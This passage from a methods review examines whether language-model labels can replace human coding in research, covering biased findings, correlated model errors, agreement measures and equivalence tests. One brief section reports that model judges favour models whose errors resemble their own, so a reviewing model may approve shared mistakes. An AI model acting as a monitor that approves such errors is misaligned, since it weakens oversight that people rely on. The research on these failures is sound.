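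Missed effects outnumber false ones mainly because miscoding tends to shrink real differences until they are no longer significant. Random labels, the extreme case, hide 93% of effects but rarely create one. GPT-4o should also have produced few false effects if its errors had been random, so its rate of 26% suggests that many of them followed a pattern related to the groups. Baumann and colleagues checked this by adding random errors to the human labels until those labels were only as accurate as a model's. On several tasks, the models' labels led to more wrong conclusions than the randomly corrupted ones.

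Even when GPT-4o's labels and the human labels both showed a significant difference in the same direction, the two estimates of its size differed by 41% on average. Only 2.7% of GPT-4o's estimates were within 10% of the human estimate.

A dishonest researcher could exploit this variation. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 98% of real effects, at least one combination hid the effect, and for 68%, at least one reversed it. These rates are high partly because 18 models and five prompts give a researcher 90 chances to get a false positive, and 90 independent tests at the 5% level would almost always produce one. But even with only the seven best models, at least one combination produced a false effect for 70% of hypotheses.

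### Does agreement predict the risk?

Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between the human coders' alpha on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. They advise researchers not to treat high human agreement as evidence that a model can replace human coders. The advice is sound, since agreement between people doesn't involve the model. But the study could hardly have detected a correlation, because Baumann and colleagues usually removed texts that people had labelled differently. This made alpha exactly 1 for most of the tasks where it was known.

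Higher agreement between a model and the human labels predicted a lower risk of a wrong conclusion, though often weakly. Across the 37 tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.02 to −0.46. On one task, a combination of model and prompt scored 0.96 and still had a 16% risk. On another, a combination that scored 0.93 had a 50% risk.

These scores are weighted F1, an average of the F1 for each answer in proportion to how common the answer is. Weighted F1 can be high when kappa is low. If a code applies to 5% of texts and a model never uses it, the model's weighted F1 is 0.93 and its kappa is zero. The examples therefore show that a high weighted F1 does not guarantee a correct finding, but a kappa of 0.93 would be considerably better evidence that the finding is correct.

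### Models with similar scores and different estimates

*Benchmark Illusion*, whose simulated drug trial appeared in the previous section, also examines real models, beginning with multiple-choice exams that developers use to compare them. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, pairs of models that each scored above 60% gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. Two models with the same score often got different questions wrong.

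Exam questions are a poor guide to coding interviews, so the reanalyses of two published studies are more relevant. The first study was a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 pupils in 30 American schools. Trained raters scored the children's argumentative writing on social studies, and their scores gave an effect size of 0.44. When eight language models scored the same writing, the benefit was significant with each model's scores, but the estimates were smaller, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35.

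Random scoring errors could explain much of this shortfall. If the effect is measured in standard deviations and a model's scores differ from the human scores only by random noise, the effect shrinks in proportion to the correlation between the two sets of scores. Gemma-3-27B's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the raters', so its estimate should have been about 0.29 (the human estimate of 0.44 × 0.65). It was 0.35, the highest of the eight. Gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation, 0.73, so its estimate should have been the closest to the human one, but it was lower than Gemma's. The models' errors must have been related to the lessons in different ways, which the correlations did not show.

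The second reanalysis used a study in which crowd workers had coded economic news on Russian state television. The study found that broadcasters were about 24 percentage points more likely to mention Russian officials in good news than in bad. Some of the eight models reproduced this result, but the labels from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B showed the opposite, with broadcasters more likely to mention officials in bad news.

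Gemma had been closest to the human estimate for the reading lessons, so a model that does well in one study can reverse the finding of another. This is a good reason to test a model on the material it will code.

On the Russian news, any two coders, including the original crowd workers, disagreed on 29% to 66% of the items. If each label was a yes/no decision, no pair could have had a kappa above 0.47. A researcher who calculated an agreement coefficient between any of these models and the crowd workers would have seen low agreement and had reason to stop before reaching the false conclusion.

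### Borderline results

A study's conclusion can change even when its estimate barely does. Baumann and colleagues count a false effect if human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and a model's labels give 0.04, although the two estimates may be nearly identical. The rate of false effects approached 70% when the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05.

The measure also counts errors caused by small samples. When Baumann and colleagues used human labels for only 1,000 texts, and no model labels, the risk was still about 20%. Those labels were correct by the study's definition, but there were too few to detect every effect found in the full dataset. An overall risk of 31% therefore doesn't mean that a model's labels are misleading in 31% of studies.

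Error rates remained substantial even when p-values were far from 0.05, so borderline cases do not explain all the wrong conclusions. Reversed effects were significant in both directions. A regression that tried to predict when conclusions would be wrong explained just 15% of the variation, using predictors that included the task, the model and its F1 score. Distance from the significance threshold accounted for only about a tenth of that 15%. Researchers would therefore struggle to tell in advance which of their findings a model would distort.

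### Human labels as the truth

All three studies treat the human coding as correct, so they may count human mistakes as model errors, particularly in the many tasks where Baumann and colleagues had only one annotator per text. A "false" effect could even be real if the human labels missed it by chance. Removing disputed texts may instead understate the risk, because the remaining texts are easier to code than those found in practice.

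*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* gives a more favourable account of the mismatches. The researchers replicated 14 political science papers with 13 models, three PhD students and 165 crowd workers, all using the same codebooks. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. Models and students tended to disagree on the same texts that the students disagreed on among themselves, and a clearer codebook reduced disagreement among both people and capable models.

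This is a better defense of the models than of the findings. If ambiguous texts are more common in one group than in another, the estimated difference between the groups may depend on which person or model coded the texts. The researchers accept that a study's statistics should include the uncertainty that such texts create.

### Older and smaller models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are weak by current standards. The strongest model Baumann and colleagues tested was GPT-4o, and they limited every answer to 20 tokens (word fragments), which left no room for the kind of reasoning that improved agreement in the humanitarian benchmark. The eight models in *Benchmark Illusion* were all free to download, and some were small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The lowest estimate for the reading lessons came from one of these, Olmo-3-7B.

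Better models would probably reduce the risk, but it is unclear by how much. Among the Llama models, the risk fell by 14 percentage points from the 1-billion to the 8-billion-parameter version, but by only 5 points from 8 billion to 70 billion. The best models from four developers all had risks between 31% and 33%. Some of the remaining risk may come from borderline results and mistakes in the human labels, which no model could remove.

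Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *No Big Deal*, ask whether researchers need the best model or can correct the bias a weaker one introduces. *Benchmark Illusion* cites them as arguing that weaker models remain useful if researchers measure the errors and test how sensitive their results are to them. This is reasonable for errors that researchers can measure, and methods exist to correct them, though the corrections make a study more likely to miss real effects.

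Recent work suggests that systematic errors persist. *Two Wrongs, No Right* tested three models on political texts and found that all of them underestimated the prevalence of opposition to abortion by 24 to 40 percentage points because they labelled too many texts neutral. None of four changes to the prompt worked for every model. Errors that large would ruin a count of opinions, but comparing the labels with human ones should reveal them.

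*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) describes a false finding in research on online conversations that came from language models' labelling errors. When the models labelled the comments, addressing someone as "you" appeared to make a conversation escalate. The paper reports that agreement with human labels did not reveal the problem and that correcting for the models' measured error rates did not fix it. One would expect this if a model is more likely to mislabel comments containing "you", because the study compares comments with and without the word, and an average error rate doesn't show how errors differ between the two groups.

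## Does agreement among several models or repeated runs show that the coding is right?

Some researchers try to validate an LLM coder with less human coding by running one model several times, or giving the same segments to several models, and reporting how well the results agree. High agreement between runs shows only that the model codes consistently. Agreement between different models is better evidence that the coding is right, but it is weaker than it looks because models tend to make the same mistakes.

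### Running one model again

Jain, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, tested whether a model finds the same themes each time it analyses an interview. Three models, with some randomness in their output, each analysed a single transcript six times. In it, a therapist describes combining art therapy with ketamine treatment. A program treated themes from different runs as the same if their descriptions were similar enough, and kappa measured whether two runs of one model contained the same themes. Average kappa over each model's 15 pairs of runs was 0.907 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.853 for GPT-4o and 0.842 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

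The study did not compare these themes with any human coding, so the figures can't show whether the themes were right. A model that makes the same mistakes on every run can have a kappa of 1 with itself. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee validity. But they also compare their results with the kappas of 0.40 to 0.60 that they consider typical of human coders, which measure agreement between different people. A fairer comparison would be with one person who codes the same interview twice.

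Reviews can mistake a model's agreement with itself for agreement with people. Aco and colleagues' review gives 0.907 as the highest kappa between models and people, but that figure is almost certainly Gemini's agreement with itself.

The kappa of 0.907 is doubtful even as a measure of stability. None of Gemini's themes appeared in all six runs, and only two appeared in five. A theme found in five runs matches in 10 of the 15 pairs of runs, which is the maximum for any theme missing from at least one run. On average, then, pairs of runs matched on at most 67% of these themes. Kappa can't be higher than observed agreement, so the published figure must come from some other way of matching themes.

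Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, provide a clearer example. Three people and five models applied a codebook of 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI tool. Four of the models coded the messages twice, with randomness set as low as possible, and kappa between the two runs ranged from 0.871 to 0.995. Yet the average Jaccard similarity between a model's codes and a person's was only 0.30, compared with 0.52 between two people, a gap that random variation between runs can't explain.

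Repeated runs help with random variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) studied models that choose the better of two answers. On average, it took 11 runs for a majority vote to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. But if a model is biased, more runs will only show the bias more clearly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 such models and found that high consistency between runs often hid a severe bias towards answers in a particular position.

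A run-to-run kappa also applies only to the prompt the researcher used. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* therefore recommends testing agreement across runs, prompts and models separately. In its demonstrations, small decisions such as the wording of the prompt or the choice of model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

### Three coders who are each right 80% of the time

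Suppose three coders each decide whether *unpredictable hours* applies to each of 1,000 segments. The code applies to half of them, and each coder codes 800 segments correctly, missing the code as often as wrongly applying it. The table compares three cases. In the first, the coders err independently. In the second, all three get the same 100 segments wrong, and each makes about 100 other errors independently. In the third, all three make the same errors.

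| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 512 | 632 | 800 |
| Two right | 384 | 237 | 0 |
| One right | 96 | 30 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 8 | 101 | 200 |
| Kappa between any two coders | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Majority vote correct | 90% | 87% | 80% |
| Unanimous codings that are wrong | 1.5% | 14% | 20% |

When the errors are independent, unanimous agreement is excellent evidence that a coding is right. The three coders agree on 520 segments and are wrong about eight of them. When half of each coder's errors are shared, about one unanimous coding in seven is wrong. Kappa between the coders rises from 0.36 to 1.00 across the table, although no coder becomes more accurate and their unanimous codings are wrong more often.

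### Models often make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. It used answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If the models had picked among the wrong answers at random, these rates would have been 33% and 13%.

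Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, tended to share more errors. But models from different companies don't always make errors independently. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The cause is unclear. Kim and colleagues point to evidence that different models represent text internally in similar ways. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain some of the overlap. Where the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error, and accurate models will both be right more often. Mistakes in reference coding done by one tired person could have the same effect.

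A random-guess baseline also underestimates how often models would share wrong answers by coincidence, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) instead used other models' choices to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They found that models whose ordinary writing differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers. Choosing five models for this kind of diversity reduced wrong majority votes by about a tenth, compared with groups of similar ability.

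### Error consistency and CAPA

Cohen's kappa is a poor measure of shared errors because two accurate coders will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. In the first column of the table, kappa is 0.36 although the errors are independent. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020 for comparing image classifiers with people, uses the same formula as kappa but a baseline that depends on accuracy. As Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain, observed overlap is the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, and the overlap expected by chance is:

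accuracy₁ × accuracy₂ + (1 − accuracy₁) × (1 − accuracy₂)

For a yes/no code, two models that are both right or both wrong have given the same answer, so observed overlap is the same as ordinary observed agreement. Error consistency differs from kappa only in its baseline. For two coders who are each right 80% of the time, that baseline is 0.64 (both right) + 0.04 (both wrong) = 0.68, compared with 0.50 for kappa. Error consistency is therefore 0 in the first column, 0.44 in the second and 1 in the third.

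When there are more than two codes, error consistency counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they chose different codes. Goel and colleagues devised chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) to correct this. CAPA measures observed agreement as the probability that two models would choose the same code if each sampled from the probabilities it assigns to the codes. A wrong code therefore adds more to agreement when both models are confident in it than when both barely prefer it. The baseline assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong codes. With five codes and two models that are each right 80% of the time, the baseline is 0.64 + 0.04/4 = 0.65. If the models gave the same code to 75% of segments, CAPA would be (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.29, ignoring the probabilities. For a yes/no code without probabilities, CAPA equals error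 consistency.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of exam questions and found that CAPA rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and nearly all LLM coders are models of this kind.

They also had nine models mark other models' written answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. A second model that reviews an LLM coder's labels may likewise approve mistakes it would have made itself.

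To calculate either measure, a researcher needs a trusted coding of at least a sample. Ordinary kappa between two models doesn't use such a coding, so it can't distinguish agreement on correct codes from agreement on wrong ones.

### How many independent votes does a panel contain?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey sampling:

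effective votes = number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × average error correlation)

With a correlation of 0.39, nine models provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of models would provide no more than about 2.6 at that correlation. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and having the models reason before answering lowered the nine-model figure from 2.2 to 1.9. By a rougher estimate, ten human labels for the same sentences were worth about 5.8 independent votes.

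The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent models with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Most of the panel's shortfall remained after Kohli allowed for how much people had disagreed about each pair, so the ambiguity of many sentences does not explain most of it.

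A panel can be useful even with few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping products, and estimated that they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed each of its members. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt.

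Reducing the correlation may still do little to reduce the number of shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether statements were true. In coding terms, if two models wrongly apply a code to shares p₁ and p₂ of the segments that lack it, and r is the correlation between these errors, both will wrongly apply it to:

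p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model makes this error on 10% of such segments, both will make it on 1% when the correlation between their errors (r) is 0, 3.3% when r is 0.26 and 4.2% when r is 0.36. Halving both error rates while r stays at 0.36 would reduce the 4.2% to 2.0%, a larger reduction than lowering r to 0.26 would give.

Gorbett and colleagues found the same thing in practice when they read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when they read the activity another way. When they used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the statements that both models in a pair accepted were false.

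### Panels as coders

Some researchers nevertheless use a majority vote of models in place of a human reference. de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, had eleven models label texts from four public datasets. The vote matched the human labels very closely where the categories were clear, with an average F1 of up to 0.987 for sorting encyclopaedia entries by type. It was less accurate at identifying why one scientific paper cites another, a task closer to interpretive coding. The datasets date from 2011 to 2019, so their labels may have been in the models' training data.

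The AI-CROWD protocol says that agreement does not imply validity, but it uses agreement to decide whether to trust the panel. Under the protocol, researchers take a vote only if alpha between the models is above 0.6, and an alpha above 0.8 counts as strong reliability. By that rule, a researcher would reject the panel with independent errors in the table above and approve the one whose members make identical mistakes. Real models can also reach a high alpha by being accurate. Two independent coders who are each right 95% of the time would have an alpha of about 0.81. Alpha alone doesn't show whether models agree because they are accurate or because they make the same mistakes.

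The protocol also rates each model by how often it matches the majority. If ten models wrongly code every mention of a rota as a complaint and the eleventh does not, the eleventh gets the lowest rating on those segments even though its coding is correct.

Studies that compare voting with single models have mixed results. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a vote of three models on harmful posts about American elections generally raised kappa with the human labels, but a vote of five did slightly worse than a vote of three. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) had models check company reports against accounting rules. The majority vote had a weighted F1 of 0.671, below the best single model's 0.713, because one model on the panel was biased. Using a correct answer for each item whenever any model gave one would have raised the F1 to 0.949, so the right answer was usually available but the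 vote often missed it.

### Using disagreement to find doubtful segments

Disagreement between models is more useful than their agreement, because it shows that at least one model is wrong or that the segment allows more than one reading. Nakamura and colleagues found that their 13 models disagreed about three times as much on texts that also divided people. They propose sending disputed texts to human reviewers, who can then correct labels and find unclear rules in the codebook. Differences between repeated runs of one model can also point to ambiguous texts, though this works better with some models than others.

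Other studies support the idea. Kohli's panel was right on 91% of the pairs where it was unanimous and 63% of the rest. In the study by Liu and colleagues, human coders had also applied a code 12% of the time when only one of the five models applied it, and 63% of the time when all five did. An expert who compared the codings without knowing their source preferred the models' almost as often as the humans', so the human coding was not always better. But the number of models that apply a code is clearly a guide to how doubtful it is.

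Checking only the segments on which models disagree misses the errors they share. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) found that a panel of seven models was more often wrong when its vote was close, but close votes accounted for only 199 of its 569 errors. Rare themes are especially easy to miss. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 32% of the codes that people applied were not applied by any model, so disagreement among the models would not have revealed them.

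In the middle column of the table, a researcher could settle all 267 disputed segments correctly and still have 101 errors. These are the errors the coders share, and they are more likely to follow a pattern than the ones the researcher corrected. If they mostly concern night staff, the comparison between day and night staff will still be wrong. To find any of them, the researcher also has to check some of the 733 segments on which the coders agree. A random sample of 50 would contain about seven of these errors.

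## When is agreement with humans good enough to replace a human coder?

A researcher who requires an alpha of 0.80 from an LLM coder may be asking for more than people achieve. When three PhD students coded texts from 14 published political science studies, their alpha was above 0.80 for one study and above 0.67 for only two others. It makes little sense to reject a model for an alpha of 0.45 if a person would do no better. Under a fixed threshold, every mismatch also counts against the model, although the human label may be wrong or just one of several defensible readings. Researchers can instead compare the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, and statisticians have recently developed formal tests for this comparison.

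### The same codebooks for people and models

The three students were the authors of the replication mentioned in earlier sections, in which Nakamura and colleagues gave people and 13 models identical codebooks. They took one concept from each study and a random sample of 100 texts, and decided whether the concept applied to each text. They did not train together or discuss difficult texts, because the models would not have known what they had decided. Their agreement varied enormously, as these seven concepts show:

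| Concept | Alpha among the three students | Average agreement between two students |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 93% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88% |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 85% |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 90% |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53% |

Alpha for commercial issues is low partly because the concept is rare. The students agreed on emotive rhetoric no more often than they would by chance.

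The models generally agreed more with the students in studies where the students agreed more with each other. In the seven studies where the students' alpha was above 0.4, the students averaged 0.61 with each other, and every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest of the 13, averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. In the other seven studies, the students averaged 0.28, and the same 12 models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44. The 165 crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did.

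People and models also had trouble with the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues held out one student at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched the held-out student on 89% of the texts where the other two agreed, but on only 66% of the rest. If the students had disagreed only because of random slips, the models would have done equally well on both groups.

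This shows that some texts are harder to code than others, but not that the harder ones have several defensible readings. Coders may disagree about a text simply because it is difficult, like the two longest bars in the experiment described earlier. In that case, a more careful reader could find the right answer.

To check whether expertise would help, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists who specialised in the subjects of two of the studies. The experts coded the ten texts from each study on which the models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least. Pairs of experts gave the same code 93% of the time for the easier texts and 60% for the harder ones. The experts matched the models, and the students, about 90% of the time for the easier texts and 56% for the harder ones. Expertise didn't settle the difficult cases, though these percentages are rough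 because there were so few texts.

Better instructions helped more. For the study of adversaries' domestic politics, the students rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and guidance on mixed cases. When they coded the same texts again, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of that gain may have come from having written the rules. But the models hadn't written them, and most of the recent ones improved too, several to between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

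The gain also reveals a weakness in the human benchmark, which compares a model with a person who has the same instructions, even if those instructions are poor. With the original codebook, a model could have matched the students with an alpha of only 0.27, and its labels would have been too unreliable for almost any purpose.

### How strong is the case for equivalence?

Nakamura and colleagues call people and recent models "observationally equivalent" coders, and see little reason to prefer attentive people for coding quality alone. They have strong evidence that models are no worse than three capable students working from the same page of instructions. They acknowledge that their evidence is weaker on whether a model can replace a trained team, because training would probably have raised the students' agreement.

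They repeated the comparison for three studies that had more detailed codebooks, developed by other researchers, and labels from the original coders. In one, on nostalgic rhetoric, the original coders had an alpha of 0.56 with each other. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.54 with them, and Gemma 3 27B averaged 0.57. The main result therefore doesn't depend on the students or on the codebooks reconstructed from published articles.

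The samples are large enough to describe a general pattern, but too small to justify using a model for a particular task. With 100 texts, each study's coefficient is only a rough estimate. The average over seven studies is more stable, but a researcher coding home-care interviews needs to know how a model performs on those interviews.

Similar average agreement also doesn't rule out differential error. Suppose the model from the earlier example, which miscoded 18 of 200 home-care segments, all by wrongly applying *unpredictable hours* to night staff, is compared with three people who each make 18 random errors. Any two of these four coders will agree on about 84% of the segments on average, whether or not the pair includes the model. The comparison therefore doesn't reveal that only the model's errors create a false difference between day and night staff.

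### Counting ambiguous texts both ways

If some texts have no single right code, a study can report a range instead of one figure. Nakamura and colleagues propose that a researcher decide which texts are ambiguous, meaning that another code would also be defensible. The lower bound for a code's prevalence treats the code as absent from every ambiguous text, and the upper bound treats it as present in all of them:

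lower bound = unambiguous texts with the code / all texts

upper bound = (unambiguous texts with the code + ambiguous texts) / all texts

If 300 of 1,000 segments clearly express *reluctance to ask* and another 100 are ambiguous, the prevalence is between 30% and 40%.

The difference between two groups' rates is smallest when ambiguous segments count only toward the lower rate, and largest when they count only toward the higher one. Suppose 30% of day-staff segments and 42% of night-staff segments clearly express reluctance, and another 5% of each group's segments are ambiguous. The rate is 30% to 35% for day staff and 42% to 47% for night staff, so the difference is between 7 and 17 points. Night staff are more reluctant however the ambiguous segments are read. If 15% of each group's segments were ambiguous, the difference could be anywhere from −3 to 27 points, and researchers couldn't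 tell which group was more reluctant.

Nobody can judge ambiguity in a very large corpus by hand, so Nakamura and colleagues estimate it from disagreement among several models and correct the estimate with a random sample. Suppose the models disagree on 12% of 10,000 segments. A researcher reads a random 1,000 and finds 40 ambiguous segments on which the models agreed and 10 clear ones on which they disagreed. Disagreement therefore undercounts ambiguity by a net 30 segments in 1,000, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 15% and the bounds will be 15 points apart.

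The researcher should count a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another reading. Counting too many texts as ambiguous only makes the range wider than necessary, but missing some can make it too narrow.

The basic bounds also assume that the labels on unambiguous texts are correct. If a model often mislabels these texts, the true prevalence may lie outside the bounds.

### Comparing the model with one coder at a time

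Before researchers can say that a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, they have to decide how much lower the model's agreement can acceptably be. Three recent tests set a limit on this shortfall and then check whether the evidence rules out a larger one.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend having at least three people code 50 to 100 items. The test compares the model with each person in turn:

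1. Hold out one person. For each segment, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same code as the model, and the share who gave the same code as the held-out person.
2. Count the segments on which the model did at least as well as the held-out person, and those on which the person did at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
3. Express both counts as shares of all segments, and test whether the model's share is larger than the person's share minus the margin.
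4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose the model and the held-out person tie on 80 of 100 segments, the model is closer to the other human coders on 8, and the person is closer on 12. The model does at least as well as the person on 88% of segments, 4 points less than the person's 92%. The model does not succeed against this person with a margin of 0.1 (p is about 0.09), but it does with a margin of 0.2 (p < 0.001).

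Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled, such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The model in the example would therefore pass against an expert and fail against a crowd worker with the same labels. They justify the larger margin for experts on the grounds that experts cost more and are more reliable, which makes them harder to match. Researchers may reasonably accept a somewhat worse coder to save money, but readers should know that the result depends partly on cost.

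The choice of margin can decide the result. Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with the recommended margins. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly all of them failed when it was below 0.05. Researchers therefore need to fix the margin, like the coefficient, in advance.

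The test is also too easy to pass when one answer dominates. In a dataset of summaries rated from 1 to 5 for consistency with the original article, the majority rating was 5 for 89% of the summaries. A model that always answered 5 would pass because it would tie with the held-out person nearly every time. Likewise, a model that never applied *reluctance to ask* could pass if the theme were rare. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items whose majority label is rare. A study of rare themes would need this weighting.

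Calderon and colleagues also offer a version for researchers who trust one expert, such as the person who wrote the codebook. It tests whether the model matches the expert better than less experienced coders do. A careless group of coders would make almost any model look good. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could exploit this, and ask them to report who the human coders were and how well they agreed.

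### Does swapping in the model lower alpha?

The other two tests put the model into a group of human coders and measure how Krippendorff's alpha changes. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) calls its version a Statistical Turing Test, because a model passes if the group's agreement looks the same with it as without it. The test replaces one person at a time with the model, recalculates alpha on many random resamples of the items, and checks whether the average stays within a margin of the human alpha. The margin is a fraction, such as one half, of the difference in alpha between two human groups that coded the same items.

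They tried the test with GPT-4o mini on film ratings and on judgements of whether statements about COVID-19 were true:

| | Human alpha | Alpha with the model replacing one person | Alpha with random labels replacing one person | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | passed |
| COVID-19 statements | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | failed |

He and colleagues attribute the failure to the knowledge that fact-checking requires. But average alpha did not fall when the model replaced a person on the COVID-19 statements, so the model more likely failed because the result was too uncertain. That group had 43 people, so replacing one hardly affects alpha, and even replacing one person's labels with random ones lowered it by less than 0.01.

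The test is also nearly impossible for a model to pass if the two human groups happen to have nearly the same alpha, because the margin is then close to zero. Another problem is that the p-value formula counts every random resample as a separate observation, so a researcher may be able to lower the p-value by drawing more resamples, without any new coding. On the film ratings, p-values tended to fall as the number of resamples rose.

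Both tests need to follow individual coders across many segments. This is often impossible when a project divides its material among many people or doesn't record who coded what. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, avoid the problem by replacing single labels instead of whole coders. Their test needs at least three human labels for each segment, but they can come from anyone. In its standard form, it works like this:

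1. Draw a random sample of segments, with replacement, of the same size as the original set.
2. For each segment, draw three human labels. Make a copy of these labels in which the model's label replaces one of them.
3. Calculate alpha for the human labels and for the mixed labels, and subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha.
4. Add the margin, which by default is one tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).
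5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the rounds.

If the human alpha is 0.70, the margin is 0.03, so alpha can fall to 0.67 and still pass the test. If the human alpha is 0.30, the margin is 0.07, so alpha can fall to 0.23.

The margin is widest when people agree least, which makes the test unreliable when they hardly agree at all. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, random labels passed 62% to 92% of the time when the human alpha was below 0.05, but never when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. They recommend using the test only if the human alpha is at least 0.2. Neither dataset used for the Statistical Turing Test would meet that threshold.

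| | Alternative annotator test | Statistical Turing Test | ALTRA-TEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the model against each held-out person | alpha before and after the model replaces one person | alpha before and after the model replaces one label per segment |
| Margin | 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the people's expertise | a fraction of the difference between two human groups | a tenth of the human disagreement |
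| A model that raises agreement a lot | can pass | fails | can pass |
| Human coding needed | at least three identifiable people | two groups, with at least two people from each coding every item | at least three labels per segment, from anyone |
| Suggested number of segments | 50 to 100 | at least 80 | about 100 |

The Statistical Turing Test is designed to detect any difference between a model and a person, so a model that raises agreement fails. The test is useful to researchers who want to imitate human variation, but a researcher who only wants reliable codes has no reason to reject a model for being more consistent than people.

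### How often do models pass?

ALTRA-TEST has the best evidence. Omar and colleagues simulated people and models with known error rates, so they knew which models should pass. With four possible codes, ALTRA-TEST approved 88% of the models that made fewer errors than people when there were 100 segments, and 98% when there were 200. On average, it approved less than 5% of the models that made more errors than people. At the same rate of wrong approvals, it approved more of the better models than did the alternative annotator test or a version of the Statistical Turing Test that also accepts models better than people.

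One hundred segments are too few for many studies of themes. With two possible codes, such as a theme being present or absent, the better models passed 82% of the time even with 200 segments. A rare theme would probably need many more segments.

The researchers also tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason before answering, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 95, or 47%, though some of the extra passes may be luck.

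Results depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed when rating restaurant reviews from one to five stars, but none passed when rating how persuasive a text was or how lonely the writer of a text seemed. The loneliness task is probably closer to interpretive coding than most of the others. The three people who rated texts for loneliness had an alpha of 0.90. When a model's label replaced one of their three, alpha fell to between 0.18 and 0.61, so models can fail at a task even when people agree closely on it.

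For one dataset, of pictures of ten kinds of objects and animals, the researchers could compare the test's verdicts with correct answers. People identified the pictures correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test can detect a model that is less accurate than people when the right answers are clear.

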